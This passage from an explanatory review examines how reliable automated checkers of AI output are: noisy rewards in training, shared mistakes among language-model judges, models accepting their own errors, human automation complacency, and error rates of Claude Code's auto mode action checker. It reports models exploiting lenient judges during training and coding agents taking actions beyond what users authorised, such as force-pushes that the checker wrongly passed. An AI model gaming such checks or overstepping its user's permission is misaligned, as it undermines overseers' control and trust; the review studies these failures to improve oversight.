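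Using the exact checker on every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the feature alongside correct work.

Training with real checkers has given mixed results. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed after the model found outputs that a language-model judge wrongly accepted. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a model against a judge that was more accurate than an answer matcher on a fixed set, but after about 450 steps the judge's reward no longer tracked the true reward. By contrast, incomplete tests for short Python programs inflated the training reward without lowering accuracy on other problems, and false acceptances didn't increase over 800 steps.

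The clearest measurement of a judge getting worse during training comes from medical questions graded against rubrics. The share of a weak judge's newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, because a single audit beforehand would miss such a change.

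### Is an imperfect checker good enough?

Two papers from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained models to write programs while flipping some of the test results. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping the rewards for up to 15% of groups of answers reduced performance by less than two points. Flipping 10% of individual rewards reduced it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

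Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used wrong reference answers instead. They found that training data from earlier work that was supposed to be 100% wrong contained some right answers, which made training look more tolerant of errors than it was. After they removed the right answers, the model was 8–10% worse on mathematics than one trained on correct data. On a task that turns questions into database queries, ordinary human labelling errors lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

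Gupta and Joshi attribute the papers' different results to different kinds of error. A random flip doesn't favor any particular wrong answer, but the wrong references in the mathematics experiment were mistakes the model itself tended to make, so the checker consistently rewarded them. The best evidence that this difference matters is that a correction designed for random errors failed on the wrong references even when the researchers gave it the true error rates.

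The amount of error also explains some of the disagreement. Zhu and Kang found their largest mathematics losses when every reference was wrong, while the mild losses in the other paper came from flipping 15% or less. Gupta and Joshi report a loss of only 1.5 points in mathematics with 10% of references wrong. The tasks and scores differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but at low error rates the findings conflict much less than the papers' titles suggest.

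Even in the optimistic paper, training with a real checker, a language-model judge with four billion parameters, stalled at a best score of 0.704, while training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871. In a series of runs with randomly flipped verdicts, the best score was 0.892 when both error rates were 5% and 0.781 when both were 50%. Verdicts carry no information at 50%, so most of that score cannot have come from the checker. Each setting had essentially one run, and according to the paper, the series does not establish whether false acceptances or false rejections matter more.

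### Evidence from one family of models

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. This matters because some Qwen models improve even when the reward is meaningless. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

Researchers disagree about what caused the gains. Some think the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Others attribute the gains to a side effect of the training procedure or to the model's general strength. Whatever the cause, a good result from this model on this benchmark is weak evidence that the checker was good enough.

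Most of the training studies are also about mathematics, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. None trained an agent on long tasks and tracked the checker's errors during training, although audits have found flaws in the checkers used for such tasks.

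## Do checkers share mistakes with each other and with the model they check?

A developer who doesn't trust one checker can add a second and accept an output only if both accept it. How much this helps depends on whether the two checkers miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 20% of wrong outputs. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In general,

share missed by both = p² + cp(1 − p)

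where p is the miss rate of each checker and c is the correlation between their misses. With c = 0.4, this gives 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16, or 10.4%. With c = 1, the second checker adds nothing and 20% of errors get through.

Language-model checkers make the same mistakes much more often than they would if their errors were independent, even when they come from different companies. Models also tend to accept their own wrong answers more often than those of other models.

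### A precedent from software engineering

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the majority output counts. The method assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, where 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without contacting each other. Ganssle, a writer on embedded software, reports that each version went through a million tests and quotes the researchers' conclusion that independence had to be rejected at the 99% confidence level.

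*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the programs in the experiment as individually extremely reliable, but several failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures to similar designs, similar reasoning, and ambiguities that several programmers read the same way. Language models trained on much the same text could have all of these in common.

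A second checker can help even when it shares some failures with the first. In the example above, it halves the number of missed errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) mentions later work by Hatton, who found that multiple versions of a program can improve reliability even when they aren't independent.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared mistakes among nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models were each wrong on 28–36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

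This correlation can be turned into an effective number of judges. If k judges have equal error rates and every two of them have error correlation c, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)c)/k times the variance for one judge. For n independent judges, the factor would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

For Kohli's panel, the effective number of judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As k grows, this number approaches 1/c, here about 2.6, so the panel would be worth fewer than three independent judges no matter how many similarly correlated judges were added.

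All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. They all chose the same wrong label on 29 of those pairs. The panel was unanimous on 319 pairs, including these 29, so its unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli gives a figure of about 0.02% for independent judges.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other collections of sentence pairs, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. This comparison slightly favors the best judge, because a team without labels wouldn't know which judge was best.

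Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, a benchmark where judges pick the better of two chatbot answers. Having the judges reason before answering the sentence questions raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

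A correlation measured over right and wrong outputs together can also be misleading. For example, two checkers might each accept 75% of wrong outputs and reject 4% of right ones, with otherwise independent errors. On a set that is half wrong, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.53, because both make most of their mistakes on the wrong outputs. Predicting how many wrong outputs both checkers will accept requires the correlation among wrong outputs alone, which is zero in this example. This effect doesn't explain Kohli's result, because the errors were also correlated within each of the three answer categories.

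### Better judges and differently built judges

More accurate judges can share more of their remaining mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels of judges on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench. The frontier judges in the second row are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
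|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight judges | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three frontier judges | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Errors were about as correlated between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40), so using a frontier judge from another company did little to avoid shared errors. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

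Independent mistakes are useful only if the judges are also accurate enough. The mixed panel had the highest effective number, but the three frontier judges were more accurate on RewardBench, although Hossain and colleagues credit the mixed panel with the best majority vote in their introduction. The mixed panel did come first on a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, with 71.3%.

The effective number can rise even when the verdicts get worse. In one test, some judges shared a bias towards one answer position, and Hossain and colleagues changed reference labels so that more errors fell on answer pairs where those judges had supported the wrong answer. The correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, although the majority was wrong more often. An average over all pairs of judges can hide a small group that makes the same mistakes.

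*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether judges with a different design make different mistakes. A decision model works like a classifier, returning probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any reasoning. Three language-model judges rated the items behind 84 of the most confident errors that one decision model, Jev, made when rating essays, dialogues and other texts. Of their verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 48%.

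Doubtful labels may explain part of this overlap. On the tasks with several human raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Whatever its cause, the overlap limits what a team can gain by letting Jev decide the easy cases and sending the rest to a language-model judge. The main benefit of this arrangement was lower cost. With the three original judges, it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points across the nine test sets, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold.

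Models also share mistakes when they answer questions rather than judge answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against one third if they had picked wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models, tested mostly on ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would probably also agree on those more often than chance.

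### When the checker makes the model's mistake

A judge that solves the problem itself and compares answers will accept a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated such judges and found that they overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models.

A judge can score a model too low even while passing most of its wrong answers. In an invented example, a judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and passes only answers that match its own. A weaker model gets 40 wrong, including the same 20, and gives the judge's wrong answer on 12 of those. The judge passes the model's 60 right answers and those 12 wrong ones, so the model scores 72% instead of 60%. A stronger model gets only ten wrong, all among the judge's 20, and matches the judge on six. The judge passes 80 of its 90 right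 answers and those six wrong ones, so this model scores 86% instead of 90%. But the false acceptance rate is 60% for the stronger model (6 of 10) and 30% for the weaker one (12 of 40).

The overlap should be largest when a model checks itself. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small open-weight models that read images as well as text. Each model answered questions about medical images, such as where an abnormality was, and then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Balanced accuracy averaged 55.5%, which gives a J of only 0.11.

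This result alone doesn't show that models favour their own errors, because a lenient checker accepts errors from every model. Jin and colleagues therefore had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, 20,394 in total, with the source hidden. Their statistical analysis accounted for some checkers being more lenient and some models' errors being more convincing. Even so, all six models had higher odds of accepting their own errors, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. At these ratios, a checker that accepted half of a group of other models' errors would accept 70–90% of comparable errors of its own.

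The researchers then tested several explanations:

- **General self-preference.** A model might favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong. In a test with equal numbers of each, models favoured their own right answers by an average of 10.5 points and their own wrong ones by 17.6. The difference of 7.1 points was statistically significant, but it came largely from one model, Gemma 4. Without it, the average difference is 3.3 points. General self-preference could therefore account for much of the effect.
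- **Ignoring the image.** When the researchers swapped the image for a similar one, 74% of false acceptances and 80% of correct acceptances survived. The verdicts did depend somewhat on the image, but this barely helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. A similar image may also show the same abnormality, so the test can't reveal how many verdicts ignored the image.
- **Influence from the proposed answer.** Seeing an answer might make the checker more likely to agree with it. But when models solved 1,503 questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they got only 8.3% right. In 75.7% of cases, they repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it.

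The last result suggests that at least some of the apparent self-preference arises because a model that reaches the same answer twice will accept it, right or wrong, without having to recognise its own style. Hiding the answer is therefore a poor remedy. When Jin and colleagues used the second solution as the check, it accepted about 90% of wrong answers, more than ordinary self-checking did.

The paper's own method, MirageCheck, uses a second solution only to find a point of disagreement. For example, if one answer places an abnormality on the left and the other on the right, the model re-examines the image without seeing either answer and reports the side. It then decides which answer that observation supports. Compared with the best alternative tested, MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy from 57.8% to 61.2% and lowered the average false acceptance rate from 58.9% to 39.5%, which still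 leaves many errors undetected. These rates come from the paper's results by dataset. Its abstract gives a smaller reduction in false acceptance, 14.6 points.

Repeated self-checking did not correct the mistakes either. After five rounds in which each model revised its answers using its own verdicts, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, accuracy stayed at about 41%. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, because these are small models on a difficult task and false acceptance varied with the type of image. In a separate comparison, it was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on ordinary ones.

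### Majority, unanimity or veto

Instead of taking a majority vote among several checkers, developers can reject an output if any checker objects (an any-rejection veto) or only if every checker objects.

The table compares these rules for three invented checkers, each with a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10%. The correlated columns assume that all three give the same verdict on 40% of outputs and err independently on the rest, so the correlation between any two is 0.4.

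| Rule | False acceptance, independent | False rejection, independent | False acceptance, correlated | False rejection, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Any rejection is enough | 0.8% | 27.1% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| All three must reject | 48.8% | 0.1% | 37.3% | 4.1% |

A majority vote reduces both kinds of error here. The veto catches the most wrong outputs but also rejects many more right ones. Correlation most weakens the veto's main advantage, catching wrong outputs, by raising its false acceptance rate about tenfold. Other patterns of shared mistakes with the same correlation would give different numbers.

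Suppose 5% of 10,000 outputs are wrong. With the correlated checkers, switching from one checker to the veto catches about 58 more errors but rejects about 975 more correct outputs, or about 17 for every extra error caught. Jain and colleagues used an intermediate rule, a veto by four of 14 judges.

A team could also act only on unanimous verdicts and send the rest to a person. With Kohli's panel, people would have had to review 681 of the 1,000 items, and the panel would still have been wrong on 29 of the other 319. Hossain and colleagues used a less strict rule, requiring three quarters of their ten judges to agree, and only 969 of 2,000 pairs qualified.

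### Adding a different kind of evidence

Running a program's tests may catch errors that a whole panel of judges misses. To measure how much this helps, Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven language models judge 3,241 programs written by other models. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the first 20% of each problem's tests.

One vote can change a seven-judge majority only when the judges split four to three, which happened on 16.2% of the programs. In the most effective version, the test result replaced a vote from the majority side, so it decided every four-to-three split. Accuracy on these programs rose from 62.1% to 81.7%, and overall accuracy rose from 82.44% to 85.62%. The panel's effective number did not clearly change, so it would not have revealed the improvement.

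In one close case, a program counted the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. For n greater than 1, it used the correct formula, 18 × 10ⁿ⁻². Four of the seven judges rejected the program, one of them after making a mistake in its own derivation. The program passed the tests, which reversed the verdict.

The tests alone had an accuracy of 87.60%. Combining them with the panel was more accurate than using the panel alone, but less accurate than using the tests alone. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 were on programs where at least five judges agreed on the wrong verdict, so a single test vote could not correct them.

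The test results also had an unfair advantage. Shu counted a program as correct if it passed the full test suite, and the partial tests came from that suite, so they could never reject a program labelled correct. Separately written tests would sometimes reject such programs, and could miss the same errors as the full suite without anyone noticing.

Adding a different kind of evidence can also increase false rejections, as it did in Mei and Douglas's study of Lean statements. Before adopting a mixed panel, a team should compare the panel's rates of false acceptance and false rejection with those of its best single checker.

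## What is automation complacency in people, and what produces it?

People become complacent about an automated system mainly when it behaves consistently and other work competes for their attention. They look at it less often and so miss some of its failures. People can also miss errors because they have been watching for hours, because errors are rare, or because they trust a machine's advice. Experiments have partly separated these causes.

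### The first experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. They also had to notice the malfunctions that the routine missed.

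The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed either low or high for some operators and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the operators with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with variable reliability.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference, so the failures were not too hard to see. Monotony can't fully explain complacency either, since watching a panel is more monotonous with nothing else to do.

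### Is checking less a mistake?

An operator who checks a reliable system less often may be making a sensible choice. A check is worth its cost when

chance of an error × share of errors the check finds × harm of an error > cost of the check

A missed failure is not enough to prove complacency, because skipping a check is sometimes the best policy. Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each missed error takes 100 minutes to repair. Checking then saves time on average only if more than 2.5% of outputs are wrong. If 1% are wrong, the best policy is to skip the check, even though anyone who does so will miss every error. To prove complacency, a researcher also has to show that the person checked less than the task warranted, which is why the usual criteria refer to monitoring less often than one should.

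The 1993 results suggest that operators were not responding to average reliability alone. The variable automation's average reliability was about midway between the low and high constant levels, but the operators who used it detected failures much better than the two constant groups did on average. This doesn't settle the question, because an unsteady system may deserve closer watching than a steady one with the same average.

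Parasuraman and Manzey's review explains complacency through attention. An operator with several tasks divides attention among them, and the automated task seems to need it least. The operator looks at its gauges less often, so they sometimes miss a failure. Unless the failure has consequences they notice, nothing prompts them to look more often.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. These findings are hard to explain if people merely weigh the drawbacks and benefits of checking, because better information about the system's failures should then change their behaviour.

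Adding a second person may not reduce automation bias much. The review found the bias in teams as well as individuals. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many automation-bias errors as people working alone. Crew members who rely on the same aid have a common reason to miss the same errors, much like language-model judges that share mistakes.

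### Long watches and rare targets

People can also miss signals with no automation to rely on. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

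Rare targets are easy to miss even early in a session. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports a separate analysis of data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items.

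| Task | How often the target appeared | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory search | 50% of images | 7% |
| Laboratory search | 1% of images | 30% |
| Game | more than 1% of the time | 8% |
| Game | less than 0.15% of the time | 73% |

The game's frequencies are for individual items, so they are not directly comparable with the laboratory's. A player might see illegal items often but rarely see any particular one.

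Vigilance experiments also differ from these searches in how long people can look. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, distinguishes a searcher's sensitivity (how well they can tell targets from harmless items) from their criterion (how much evidence they require before reporting a target). Suppose a screener's suspicion of each bag could be scored. Harmless bags score 0 on average and bags with a weapon score 2.5, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The screener could report a weapon whenever the score is above 1, or only when it is above 2.

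| Criterion | Weapons missed | Harmless bags flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 16% |
| 2 | 31% | 2% |

The screener's sensitivity is the same in both rows. If ten of 1,000 bags contain a weapon, the stricter criterion prevents about 135 false alarms but adds two or three misses. It is better only if a miss does less than about 56 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is very unlikely when the missed item is a weapon.

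Real searchers seem to make this kind of shift. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter (95% interval 1.46–2.14), but their sensitivity did not change reliably (0.13 standard deviations, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

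The criterion shifted further when searchers found out after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so searchers may learn to expect nothing. When people classify items one at a time without feedback, the opposite can happen, and they start to include borderline cases as clear examples of a category become rare.

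The average shift is probably somewhat exaggerated. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects came with enough data to include.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rarer targets. The two explanations are hard to fully reconcile, because someone who answers "nothing there" without looking will miss more targets, but this would normally lower their measured sensitivity too, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable drop.

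Some misses are hasty responses. In one experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught their own mistakes, so they had been able to see the target. Other remedies have been less successful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was mixing in short periods with many targets, during which searchers received feedback. This also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it made the criterion less strict.

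Like the variable automation of 1993, that remedy regularly gave people periods with more to find. Planting known errors among the outputs reviewers see could have a similar effect, though a team doing this would have to watch for extra false alarms.

### People who review AI output

Researchers have recently begun to look for complacency in people who use generative AI. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 participants, including one with 160 service employees. It defines AI complacency as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output even when it contains errors. The aviation research does not require complacency to be intentional, so the two groups of studies may be measuring partly different things.

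In these experiments, people with little accountability for monitoring the AI's output were more likely to confirm false information. Complex tasks and heavy workloads strengthened the effect, as the attentional account predicts. Making people accountable for the results of their work weakened the link between complacency and acting on wrong output.

The effect of accountability suggests that some neglect is a choice, because accountability gives neglect worse consequences for the person checking without making errors easier to see. This also fits the finding that instructions alone don't prevent automation bias, since an instruction may not change those consequences. However, one of the study's main outcomes was willingness to oversee AI output, which is weaker evidence than a count of the errors people found.

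In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some said they deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, while others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention. The researchers then had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent and counted errors directly.

Each person did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly wrong in another and silently wrong in the third. Participants could run a set of automated checks but could not read them. Silently wrong code passed these checks, while visibly wrong code failed them and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code.

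Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Those who found the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone to repairing the defect rather than looking for it.

Most participants did their own checks in addition to the automated ones, but these often couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total charges, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero.

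Participants examined a risk specific to the task in 40 of the 71 cases, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35, they had the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. Recording how often someone looks would not detect this kind of failure.

The share of silent defects that participants fixed also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. The beginner and advanced groups were small, with six and seven people, but the pattern suggests that some participants missed defects because they lacked the skill to find them rather than because of complacency.

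After seeing their first-round results, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28%. They were no more likely to check beyond the automated tests (91% of cases, compared with 92%), but more of their checks were relevant and they recognised more of the defects. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more watchful. When a silent defect came in the task right after the failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. The researchers suggest that the extra scrutiny fades quickly, but call the evidence preliminary because the second group had only six people.

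Fading scrutiny would not fully explain the result. Participants caught about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the warning's effect had only worn off, detection should have returned to roughly that level, not fallen to 9%. Chance or harder tasks may account for much of the gap, though it remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Over the whole experiment, detection was almost the same before and after a visible failure.

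### When an automated checker has already passed the output

Reviewers often know that an automated checker has accepted what they are about to read. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests. A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study described the same reasoning, but participants relied on the automated checks alone in only six of the 71 cases with a silent defect.

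The experiment can't show whether the passing result made people check less. Every silent defect came with a passing result, so no group reviewed the same faulty code without a passing result. The visible failures aren't a suitable comparison because they came with a comment describing what was wrong. A better test would give reviewers identical code, tell only half of them that it had passed, and count the checks they made and the defects they found.

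If people do check less after a pass, they may be right to. Suppose 20% of programs are wrong before testing and the test suite rejects 10% of the right ones. If the suite accepts 5% of the wrong programs, only 1.4% of those that pass will be wrong. A reviewer could reasonably skip the check in the earlier example, where checking was worthwhile only when the error rate was above 2.5%. But if the suite accepts 75% of the wrong programs, 17% of those that pass will be wrong, and the reviewer should still check. The right amount of checking therefore depends on the false acceptance rate, which reviewers seldom know.

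In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, half of the agent's programs that initially passed the checks were defective, so a pass did not justify less scrutiny. Participants did not know this at the start, so their lapses may have come from misjudging the checks' quality as well as from inattention.

The errors that remain after a check may also be harder for a person to find. A test suite removes programs that fail in obvious ways, and the faulty programs that remain fail only on inputs that nobody tested. A reviewer could therefore work as carefully as before and still catch a smaller share of errors. To measure complacency, a researcher has to compare how often reviewers catch the same errors when they are shown that the check passed and when they are not.

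### Questions to ask about a machine

The experiments on people suggest ways to test the behaviour of automated checkers without deciding whether a machine can feel trust or boredom. Each test gives the checker the same wrong outputs in two situations and compares its false acceptance rates.

| Question | Comparison | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Does detection fall with time on task? | The same errors early and late in a session | Vigilance decrement |
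| Does detection fall when errors are rare? | The same errors among many other wrong outputs and among few | Missed rare targets |
| Does detection fall after another source has vouched for the output? | The same errors with and without a report that they passed an earlier check | Complacency and automation bias |

The tester should also measure the false rejection rate in both situations. If false acceptances rise while false rejections fall, the checker may only need more evidence before it rejects an output, like a screener with a stricter criterion for reporting a target. If both rise, the checker has become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. A test that uses only wrong outputs can't distinguish these cases.

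A fall in detection still wouldn't show what caused it. In the 1993 experiment, operators caught the failures when monitoring was their only task, which was the best evidence that they could see them. The equivalent test for an automated checker is to present each missed error again on its own, with no long session before it and no report of an earlier approval. If the checker still accepts the output, it probably can't recognise the error, and the miss isn't evidence of complacency.

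If the checker catches the error on its own but misses it in the other situation, the tester can compare how much work it did each time, such as how many files it opened or tests it ran. If it did less work when it missed the error, it would resemble an operator who stops looking at a gauge. If it did the same work and found the same evidence but changed its verdict, reduced checking would not be the cause.

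## Do automated checkers become less watchful over long sessions or when errors are rare?

Language-model checkers can miss more errors in very long records, but there is little evidence that they tire as people do. In one direct comparison, people stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, while the checker kept stopping them at the same rate. Whether checkers behave differently when errors are rare is still an open question.

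### People and a checker judging the same commands

The comparison comes from tests of auto mode, Claude Code's action checker, that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

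The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' objections to auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). This suggests that the commands auto mode misses are also harder for people to spot.

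Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

The testers' decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but it could have other causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached a 50th prompt may have been clicking through faster from the start. They had also seen more harmless prompts, so the effect of time can't be separated from the effect of rarity. Even the early testers missed 83% of the commands, so most of the gap between people and the checker existed before anyone had time to tire.

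Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in this study, so the comparison covers only one of the two kinds of error.

### Approval fatigue

Outside the study, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, according to newer figures from Anthropic. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users review plans more closely. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and the 97% approval rate is no better evidence of inattention than the earlier 93%. The tester study is better evidence because every command it counted should have been rejected.

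Many users have also chosen to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and Anthropic considers many of these rules almost equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. For these users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is often no review.

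Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages would also differ if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

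### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Auto mode's cautious first stage outputs a single token, yes or no. The second stage re-evaluates only what the first stage flagged. It receives the same input but generates reasoning before its verdict.

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together. The rates were measured on 10,000 real, ordinary actions by employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak private data.

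| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions allowed | Data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false rejections, but more than doubled the false acceptance rate for overreaching actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage would prevent about 810 needless blocks and let through one more dangerous action. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm that action would do.

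Youden's J barely changes, from 0.85 with one stage to 0.83 with both. The second stage therefore works much like a stricter criterion for blocking and does little to help the checker tell dangerous actions from harmless ones.

The 17% is rough, since it corresponds to nine misses among only 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared repository. Anthropic tried changing the prompt, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

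### An independent test with far more misses

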